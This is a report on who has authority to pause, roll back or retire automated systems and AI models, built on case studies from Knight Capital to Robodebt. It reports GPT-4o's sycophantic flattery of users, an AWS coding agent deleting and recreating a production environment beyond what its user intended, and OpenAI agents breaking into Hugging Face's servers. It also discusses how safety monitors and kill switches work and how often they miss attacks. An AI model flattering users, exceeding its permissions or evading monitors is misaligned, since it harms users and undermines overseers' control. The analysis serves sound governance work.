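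The committee's present rules may not allow such a fast stop. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* provides for monthly meetings, with extra ones for special topics, and lets the committee endorse or defer AI tools. Endorsement requires unanimous approval from the voting members present. The charter has no procedure for suspending a model already in use. If members applied the unanimity rule to a pause, one objector could keep a faulty model running. The committee evidently found a way to act in 2020, perhaps more because of its chair and its standing in the hospital than because of its written powers.

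### OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's postmortem from the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company came to release the update and how it withdrew it.

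OpenAI has experienced staff test each new model by talking to it before launch, and some of them said this one's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these favorable results against the testers' impressions and chose to launch, a decision it later wrote was "the wrong call."

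OpenAI attributes that decision to "we" and does not identify a person or committee. The testers could evidently raise doubts but not block a release. At the time, certain safety tests could stop a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no similar rule for stopping a model that behaved badly toward ordinary users, so the testers had to persuade colleagues who had data supporting the launch.

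Withdrawing the update was much quicker. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend, while users complained publicly that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI considered the problem clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. This was in effect an overlay, and it reduced the harm within hours. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Less than a week passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

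OpenAI had good reason to expect the version it restored to work, because that version had been serving users days before. But Knight's engineers restored a version that nobody had tested with the new orders. A firm should therefore test its earlier version under current conditions before an emergency.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even where the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some updates early. These changes give a worried tester a stronger case. But the company did not give testers a veto or name the person who would decide when their impressions conflict with the quantitative results.

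### The limits of postmortems as evidence

Investigators mostly study failures. If a trading firm's engineer had disconnected a faulty router after 40 seconds in 2012, the firm would have lost a little money and the SEC would probably never have written an order. This focus on failures makes it hard to tell what distinguishes firms that stop a system in time. If nine in ten trading firms had no procedure for halting a router, about nine in ten disasters would occur at firms without one, even if such a procedure made no difference. To show that procedures help, researchers would also need to know how common they are among firms whose routers failed harmlessly.

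The successful stops on record are also a biased sample. Michigan's pause was documented largely because the committee's chair also does research on sepsis models, and OpenAI's because millions of people noticed the fault. Unnecessary stops are probably even rarer in the published record. A hospital that paused a reliable model for a month and missed treatable cases might never find out, and would have little reason to write about it if it did.

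Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Knight's 97 e-mails look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened at 9:30, but the staff who received them didn't know that, and they generally ignored messages from the system that sent them. JPMorgan's $6.3 billion projection looks accurate because the actual loss was so close to it, but it was an estimate of what the bank could lose, and the manager who rejected it may have seen other estimates from the same measure that proved too high. If house prices had kept accelerating in 2021, Zillow's overlays might now be cited as an example of good human judgment.

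Judging how reliable testers' warnings are also requires knowing how often they were wrong. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its postmortem, but it did not publish how often testers had doubts about an update. Their doubts were valuable evidence if they had them only about this update, but if they had doubts about all five, a rule of stopping whenever testers had doubts would have blocked every release, including those that benefited users.

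The cost of stopping also matters. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million for each minute of the fault. If staff had seen only a 10% chance of a fault that serious, the expected cost of waiting would still have been $1 million a minute, probably far more than the cost of a brief outage. Staff learned the size of the loss only later, but a firm can do this calculation in advance for a range of possible faults and give staff a threshold at which to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

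The people who write postmortems also have interests. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) criticized the bank's task force for going easy on Dimon, because it had found his conclusions about himself "consistent" with its own views. OpenAI and Michigan's committee chair were describing their own decisions. Zillow and the shareholders who sued it each had money at stake. The SEC was more independent, but it was enforcing a rule about controls and procedures, so it looked for missing ones and had less reason to ask whether anyone at Knight had wanted to stop the system and felt unable to. Public inquiries that can compel testimony, such as the one into Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, are better able to answer that kind of question.

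These five cases are most useful for showing how a stop can fail, but they can't show how often such failures happen. One example is enough to establish that a rollback can spread a fault, or that a risk limit can become ineffective when the people it restrains supply the model it relies on.

### The cases compared

In all five cases, somebody had the technical means to stop the system or undo the change well before anyone did. The cases differed more in whether the people who noticed the problem could reach someone willing to act. Michigan's nurses had a committee that listened to them. At Knight, senior staff watched the positions grow, but no rule required anyone to disconnect the system. At JPMorgan, the risk managers doubted their own independence.

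| | Who saw the problem first | Who had authority to stop it | Who had the technical means | Time until the stop | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff received e-mails before the market opened; senior staff saw positions grow at the open | Nobody identified | The technology team | About 45 minutes of trading | A penalty, and an outside review of code installation, limits and incident response |
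| JPMorgan, 2012 | Risk staff, through breached limits and a loss projection | A risk committee approved the model; the office's senior managers could halt trading | Whoever ran the model could restore the old one | About two months to halt trading; the old model was back by May | The office returned to its traditional work |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Unclear; outside analysts published signs of overpayment in October | Executives | Purchasing managers, who allegedly applied the overlays | More than four months, if the allegations are right | Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its staff |
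| University of Michigan, 2020 | Nurses | The clinical AI committee | Presumably the hospital's IT staff | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission | Alerts apparently resumed later; nobody has published who decided this |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Some testers had vague doubts before launch; users complained afterwards | Nobody identified | OpenAI's engineers | About three days from full release to the start of the rollback | Bad behavior became a ground for blocking a launch |

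## Who can stop an AI agent or a model that a supplier runs?

An AI agent is harder to stop than the alerts that the University of Michigan's hospital silenced or the model that OpenAI replaced, because it acts inside other systems. Its language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools, such as an e-mail account, a purchasing system or a company's servers, which usually have their own administrators. If a supplier runs the model, people outside the company can also switch it off. SR 26-2 excludes agents, so it doesn't help American banks divide these powers.

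### Stopping a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that reads stock levels, chooses vendors, places orders and schedules payments. One Saturday, after a vendor changes its catalog, the agent starts ordering 500 boxes of bolts whenever the factory needs 500 bolts. A warehouse supervisor notices the confirmation e-mails and calls the IT help desk.

The engineers who run the agent can halt its current task, but orders already waiting in the purchasing system will still go out. The security team can revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in. This blocks the agent from every system that relies on those credentials, but it also stops payroll if the payroll software uses the same login. The purchasing system's administrators can block the agent there and leave its other access alone. None of these steps cancels an order that a vendor has accepted.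 A buyer has to ask the vendor to cancel it, and the vendor may refuse or charge a fee.

The table gives one plausible division of authority. Companies will differ, and in a small one the same person may appear in every row.

| Step | Who can carry it out | Whose permission it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the running task | The engineers who run the agent | The agent's owner | Orders already in the queue |
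| Revoke the agent's credentials | The security team | The head of security, and the owners of any software that shares the login | Orders already placed |
| Block the agent in the purchasing system | That system's administrators | The head of purchasing | E-mails the agent can still send to vendors |
| Hold payments | Finance staff | The finance director | The company's debts to vendors |
| Cancel orders | Buyers | The head of purchasing and each vendor | Fees, and goods already on the road |
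| Restart the agent | The engineers who run it | The agent's owner, after purchasing and security agree | Whether the repair works |

Some products combine several of these steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Fewer people have to act with a product like this, but the manufacturer still has to decide who may use it and whether someone allowed to halt one session may also halt the whole account.

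If every step needs a different manager's consent, each added step makes a delay more likely. If each of four managers answers the phone within ten minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four will answer in time only 66% of the time. The manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by working out beforehand which single step ends most of the harm. Here that step is blocking the agent in the purchasing system, which stops new orders even if nobody in finance or security answers. Under EU trading rules, a firm should similarly be able to withdraw all its orders by a single decision.

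Reversing completed actions can usually wait until Monday, and probably should, because a buyer who cancels everything the agent ordered that day will also cancel the correct orders. To tell the correct orders from the mistaken ones, the buyer needs a record of what the agent ordered and why.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had been deployed to make certain changes and determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that no second person had to review their changes, according to The Decoder's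 *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

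The two accounts give different causes, but in both, an agent worked with permissions that were too broad, and apparently nobody besides the engineer had to approve what it did. Kiro's requests for authorization go to the person using the tool, so they don't add a second approver. An engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, as Amazon says, but would have had to choose the deletion. An agent with the same permissions can choose it for an engineer who expected a less drastic change.

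Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). This could mean that a colleague reviews who gets access or reviews each change. Reviewing each change would be much stricter for an agent that makes dozens of changes an hour. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say who noticed the fault or who could have stopped Kiro halfway, so the case is better evidence about approving an agent's actions than about interrupting them.

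Amazon's shopping website had several outages in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement. In a later statement, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

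If this is accurate, a person had full control of the change and still made it. A senior engineer's signature would have helped only if that engineer had known the wiki was out of date. Only the December change in approval rules is undisputed.

### Automatic stops

Approval beforehand cannot catch every mistake, and a person may be too slow to stop an agent that is already working. OpenAI changed its response procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

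The rule settles what to do when nobody is sure, which Knight Capital's engineers had no guidance on. Thirty minutes is still too long for some systems; at Knight's average loss of about $10 million a minute, that delay would have cost about $300 million. A person also has to carry out the pause, so the agent could keep running if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove that delay. Whether a company gains from automation depends on how often its alarms are right. Suppose an alarm is real with probability p, a real fault does H dollars of harm a minute, a person needs t minutes to reach the correct decision, and an unnecessary pause costs C. Stopping the agent automatically is cheaper than waiting for the person if

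p·H·t > (1 − p)·C.

If the purchasing agent's wrong orders cost $1,000 a minute, a person takes 30 minutes to stop it, and an unnecessary pause costs $6,000, the manufacturer should automate the stop when more than about 17% of alarms are real. If wrong orders cost only $20 a minute, it should wait for a person unless more than 91% are real. The word "severe" in OpenAI's phrase therefore matters a great deal, and each company needs to decide who sets that threshold, because an engineer tired of being woken by false alarms has a reason to raise it.

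An automatic stop also doesn't work when the monitor misses the fault. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run, according to Axios. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so the monitor might do better on ordinary faults like the bolt orders. The warehouse supervisor who sees the confirmation e-mails still needs a way to get the agent stopped when the monitor hasn't raised an alert.

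Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an article on X in October 2026 that an authorized person must always be able to halt a model, even in the middle of a task. He compared this power to an emergency brake, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. He wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. In his view, companies should decide for themselves what a model may access, keep those controls outside the model, and never let a model be the only check on its own work.

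This is compatible with OpenAI's goal, since a company can use automatic stops and also let a person stop the agent at any time. The two would conflict only if software could restart an agent after a person had stopped it. The EU's trading rules avoid a related problem by requiring a designated staff member's action before an algorithm that has shut itself down can run again.

Nadella leaves each company to choose who is authorized to stop an agent. Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause problems that are easy to miss when the stop is compared to an emergency brake. If the purchasing agent has cancelled the old bolt contract but not yet signed the new one, halting it leaves the factory with no supply. The person with the right to stop it therefore needs to see which tasks are half finished and have someone available to finish them by hand.

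### What a customer can switch off

Most companies rent models that run on a supplier's computers, and they pay for the answers to the requests they send. A customer can stop sending requests at any time. It can test the model's answers but usually can't inspect the model itself, keep a copy, or prevent the supplier from changing or withdrawing it.

An organization may not be able to reliably stop a model that is built into other software. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* warns that a setting may hide an AI assistant from users while the software continues to process their data, and that a later update may turn the feature back on. In April 2026, Google gave its Gemini model default access to the e-mail, files, chats and calendars of every user of its office software, within one to three days of announcing the change. According to Google's documentation, disabling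 a single data source can take up to 48 hours. An administrator who disabled these sources on the day of the announcement might therefore have been too late to prevent Gemini from gaining access.

The software vendor may rent the model from another company, with which the customer has no contract. If the human resources department finds that its recruiting software has begun to misjudge applicants, it can complain to the vendor, but the vendor may not be able to restore last month's model either.

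### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a US government directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign-national employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

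Anthropic disabled both products for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could therefore comply with the government's restriction only by pausing access for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

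The government also controlled the restart. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, nearly three weeks after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

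The service customers got back was slightly different because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that blocked requests go to an older model. A company that had approved Fable 5 for its programmers on June 10 would have needed to test it again in July.

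The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the suspension was justified. The government feared that hostile actors could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), considers Anthropic's defense awkward given the company's earlier warnings about how dangerous such a model could be. The firm also cites Anthropic's long dispute with the administration as a reason to doubt that the order was neutral regulation. The suspension had the same effect on customers that depended on the model, whichever side was right.

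The episode shows that customers can lose access to a model within hours, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage that does. Customers had been using Fable 5 for three days, so few could have rebuilt important work around it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. An order against a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would probably do more damage.

### How much notice suppliers give

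Suppliers also routinely withdraw models as they release new ones, and they give customers more warning in these cases. Notice periods vary considerably between OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), AWS (*Model lifecycle*) and Microsoft.

| Supplier | Usual minimum notice | When it can be shorter | What the customer can do at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialized variants | Safety or compliance concerns; preview models may get about two weeks | Sometimes buy dedicated capacity |
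| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | The policy lists no exception | Move to another model, since requests fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model (launched since September 7, 2026) | OpenAI's exceptions apply to at least one of its models | Continue only by private arrangement with the model's developer |
| Microsoft Foundry (May 2026 policy) | 60 days, although the customer can see the date from launch | Emergency retirement over security or compliance | Accept an automatic upgrade on standard plans, or let the service stop |

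Customers can't always rely on a supplier's stated minimum notice period. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, without explaining why the six-month minimum didn't apply. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5. Customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock may have a different shutdown date, because Anthropic lets Bedrock set its own schedule.

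Sixty days is short for a company that has to validate a model before using it. A bank that needs three weeks to choose a replacement, six to test it and two for a committee to approve it will miss the deadline by about two and a half weeks. Microsoft sets its retirement dates 18 months ahead, which helps with planning, but it names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before the retirement. It does not grant extensions. Customers on its standard plans can refuse the automatic upgrade, but their application will then stop working on the retirement date.

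These rules also limit rollback to an earlier version. A hospital that runs its own software can keep the earlier version on a server, as the hospitals in the sepsis study did. A company that rents a model can return to the earlier version only while the supplier still offers it. According to AWS, if a model on Amazon Bedrock is due for retirement, a customer who hasn't used it for 15 days may lose access to it. A company that keeps an old model only for emergencies could therefore lose it unless somebody sends it a few requests every week.

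### Contract terms and fallback plans

A contract can give a customer some of the control it lacks technically. According to TechTarget, customers can negotiate terms that require the vendor to disclose which company's model it uses, give notice before material changes, and get approval before adding certain AI features. They can also ask for the right to have a feature disabled and to run audits that check it is off. Robert Kirk, who runs an AI consultancy, told TechTarget that a vendor can remove a setting in a later release without breaking the agreement, whereas a contractual commitment on customer data continues to apply.

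Kirk explains why approval of changes matters with the case of a large broker-dealer that had spent months reviewing a list of words its software should look for in employees' e-mails. When the firm switched on an added language feature, the software searched for much more than the listed words and flagged millions of items, far more than staff could check. "What went into production was not what had been reviewed," Kirk said. The firm had the authority to shut the system down and did so, but it had no adequate replacement for the work. It still had to have the flagged e-mails reviewed because it couldn't assume they were harmless.

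Standard contracts protect the supplier's right to stop service more than the customer's right to keep using it. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, let it suspend access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, if a customer breaks certain rules, or if the law prohibits it from providing them. In a June 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises "the Services" for an agreed term. That wording secures access to AI services for the term, but apparently not to any particular model.

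A large customer might negotiate longer notice before a retirement, a period in which the old and new versions both run, or a refund if the supplier suspends access. The manufacturer would also want immediate notice from the supplier if the purchasing agent is suspended, because somebody would have to finish or cancel any order the agent left incomplete. No contract could have kept Fable 5 running for foreign customers in June, since a supplier can't promise to break the law. Customers in that position can usually hope for money at most, and Mishcon de Reya recommends that they find out what remedies they have.

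Organizations that use a supplier's model therefore also need a fallback. Mishcon de Reya advises companies to map what depends on each supplier and to plan for losing a model at 48 hours' notice or less. Regulators may also ask banks and hospitals about this. Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model has the same purpose, although Microsoft sells access to many developers' models and would benefit if customers bought several.

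A second supplier protects against a commercial dispute or a technical failure, but less well against government intervention. In the same month as the Fable 5 order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request, Axios reported. A British company whose main and backup suppliers are both in San Francisco could lose the newest models from both. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, concludes that a model's availability no longer depends only on the service contract.

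A company can reduce this risk by downloading a model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No supplier can switch off or retire that copy, and the company can return to it after a failed upgrade. But the company has to run and secure the model itself, and may have to accept a less capable one. A court or government could still forbid its use.

The cheapest fallback for the purchasing agent may be people. Buyers who still place a tenth of the orders by hand will know the vendors and the system well enough to take over for a week. The manufacturer should also decide in advance who may order the switch to the backup, whether that is another model or the buyers. Otherwise, the engineer on duty may have a tested replacement ready on a Friday evening and still have to wait until Monday for approval.

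## Who decides to withdraw a model for good?

Suppliers set retirement dates for the models they rent out, and customers have to meet them. An organization that controls its own model has no such deadline and can keep a mediocre one for years without anyone deciding to. A pause usually follows an event, such as a surge in false alerts, but the reasons to retire a model tend to build up slowly, as errors increase or better alternatives appear, so the decision is easy to postpone.

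The people who decide whether to retire a model are often the ones who sponsored it. A bank's head of lending who championed a loan model has the same reason to delay retiring it as to delay pausing it. Five years after buying the model, the bank may also have halved its team of underwriters (the staff who assess applications), and the newer ones may never have judged an applicant without a score. The model therefore becomes harder to withdraw each year, even if it doesn't improve.

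### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing choice that one is responsible for. In 1976 Barry Staw had 240 business students play the financial executive of a company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw invented results in which the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups each averaged less than $10 million.

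Later tests have found weaker evidence for this effect. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) did not find it among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, lists that failed attempt and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support.

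A bank therefore shouldn't assume that psychology alone will make a sponsor keep a failing model. But the students lost nothing by admitting a mistake, while the head of lending might lose a bonus or promotion. Those incentives could keep a bad model running even if the effect Staw reported is small.

### What ended other systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. They studied 12 of them closely and interviewed 23 people. Of the 61, only 31 had gone into regular use. Twelve ended during development or after a trial, and the other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

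| What contributed to the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical press investigations | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| The agency's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
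| A company withdrew its product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so they can't show which factor was decisive. They also don't separate junior staff from managers or identify cases where whoever held the budget refused to keep paying. Outside pressure was common in the 31 cancellations of systems already in use. Of these, 17 involved critical media coverage, and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge.

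*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms in at least one place, mostly by their own choice, and few explained why. Some tried to repair the algorithm first, as Epic did when it rebuilt its sepsis model.

Some organizations withdraw a model by choice but under pressure. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool for screening child-welfare calls for four years. It dropped the tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, and a US senator had also contacted the department about the tool.

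Withdrawals forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. Johnson and colleagues also found that chatbots and other stand-alone products were easier to abandon than algorithms built into an agency's routine. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials rushed to train human assessors.

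Both studies relied heavily on press reports and public documents. A bank that quietly replaced an outdated loan model would probably appear in neither, so the studies likely overestimate how often journalists and courts cause a model to be retired. They are better evidence about harmful public systems, whose owners may have little reason to act until someone outside the organization objects.

### Five years of doubts about Robodebt

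Robodebt was a simple averaging rule that learned nothing from data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how it had lasted so long. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was high enough to reduce a fortnight's benefit and the person had not explained the discrepancy, DHS claimed an overpayment.

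Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year makes it look as if the person earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 with no income. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

Officials, lawyers and tribunal members repeatedly raised doubts. The table draws on the commission's overview and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

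| When | Who raised the doubt | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy | DSS officials, who passed the concern to DHS | DHS kept developing the proposal |
| February 2015 | DHS, in a briefing saying that the law would have to change | Scott Morrison, the social services minister | He approved further work; in March a Cabinet committee approved a version that didn't mention averaging |
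| Early 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer | Her managers, then the head of DHS | The commission found that the head of DHS failed to engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The acting head of DHS, who asked for legal advice | DHS lawyers | The commission found that the permanent head stopped the work on her return |
| March 2017 | A tribunal that ruled averaging unlawful in one person's case | DHS | DHS didn't appeal, but kept averaging |
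| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | DSS | DSS never had the advice finalized or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers | The government | The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November |

The tribunal could override individual debts but could not end the scheme. DHS complied with each ruling in the case it decided but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could only report and recommend.

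Ministers had more power, but the minister who ran the scheme in 2017, Alan Tudge, didn't think he could end it. He improved the online system and added a manual step before averaging. The commission accepted that he believed a Cabinet decision bound him to keep the scheme's basic features, but said he could still have investigated them and raised concerns with a more senior minister. Cabinet could have retired the scheme by reversing its decision, but the proposal it had approved concealed the scheme's main defect, the averaging.

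A pause in 2017 didn't lead to retirement either. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS paused the online system in January to fix problems recipients had with it, and resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April that the system complied with the law. The Attorney-General's Department instead describes a partial suspension of averaging from February to August, for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. Either way, DHS repaired the process during the pause and kept the averaging rule.

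The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on bad information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a DHS manager who misled DSS officers in 2015. It found that the other four people referred to it, including Morrison and former DHS head Kathryn Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

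Even if people cling to choices they are responsible for, replacing the decision-maker achieves little when the new one depends on advisers with a past position to defend. Renée Leon, who took over DHS in September 2017, had not built the scheme. By her account, she asked the department's chief counsel more than once whether it was lawful and was assured that it was. The royal commission considered the chief counsel to be in a difficult position, because frank advice would have raised the question of why she hadn't given it in 2017. The chief counsel was one of the four people whom the anti-corruption body cleared.

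Two people with debts finally forced a decision by going to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but government lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General for advice. That advice led the government to settle the second case and accept a court declaration against averaging.

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme's flaw was simple to explain, and officials had known of it before launch. A machine-learning model with a subtler flaw could be even harder to retire.

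### Preparing for retirement

A model needs an owner who must raise the question of retirement with whoever can decide it. Taylor had the evidence at DHS and Cabinet had the authority to act on it, but several people between them had reasons not to pass the problem on. The owner may be the model's sponsor, so the decision-maker also needs evidence from someone else. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of a predictive policing system it was testing, and Redden and colleagues report that the review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system.

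The organization should also set criteria for retirement before the model goes live, when nobody has results to defend. Canada's E-23 lists possible reasons for retiring a model, but each bank has to set its own numerical thresholds. At DHS, such criteria could have forced a response to two warnings. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond, far more than the budget allowed for. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it. A written rule to end the scheme if more than, say, 30% failed to respond would have made that result harder to withhold.

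A review date forces someone to apply the criteria. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a similar deadline for legal advice. An agency would have three months from receiving a draft to get it finalized or record why it had not. Under that rule, DSS would have had to deal with the August 2018 draft by that November, about a year before the scheme ended.

Keeping a fallback in place is easier than rebuilding one. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for when the algorithm is no longer in use. A bank could have underwriters assess a small share of applications without the score, much as the manufacturer's buyers still place some orders by hand. Those assessments would also provide a benchmark for the model.

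DHS had a fallback because its officers had manually reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year before Robodebt. But the government had planned on 866,857 reviews and counted the savings in its budget. A check on what depends on a model should therefore cover budgets and staffing plans as well as other software.

Someone must also decide what to do about the model's past outputs. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues examined, owners who abandoned an algorithm after deployment did not revisit its earlier decisions. A company that retires a biased recruiting tool, for example, would have to decide whether to reconsider the applicants the tool rejected.

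### Should approval expire?

An organization could approve each model for a fixed term, such as two years, and switch it off at the end unless someone signs a renewal. With open-ended approval, a model can stay in use simply because nobody decides whether to retire it.

Robodebt suggests that requiring a signature for renewal would not be enough. A two-year approval from March 2015 would have run out in March 2017, at the height of public criticism. Around that time, the head of DSS signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme operated lawfully. The royal commission found that he had not made inquiries to satisfy himself that this was true. He might well have signed a renewal in the same way. Requiring an opinion from the Solicitor-General would have been a stricter test, since the one given in 2019 led to the end of the averaging within about two months.

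Renewals also cost money, and good models may lapse by mistake. Suppose a review costs R, and with probability p it removes a bad model that would otherwise have stayed for m more years, doing D of harm a year. With probability w, a good model lapses through an oversight, at a cost of L. The review pays for itself if

p·m·D > R + w·L.

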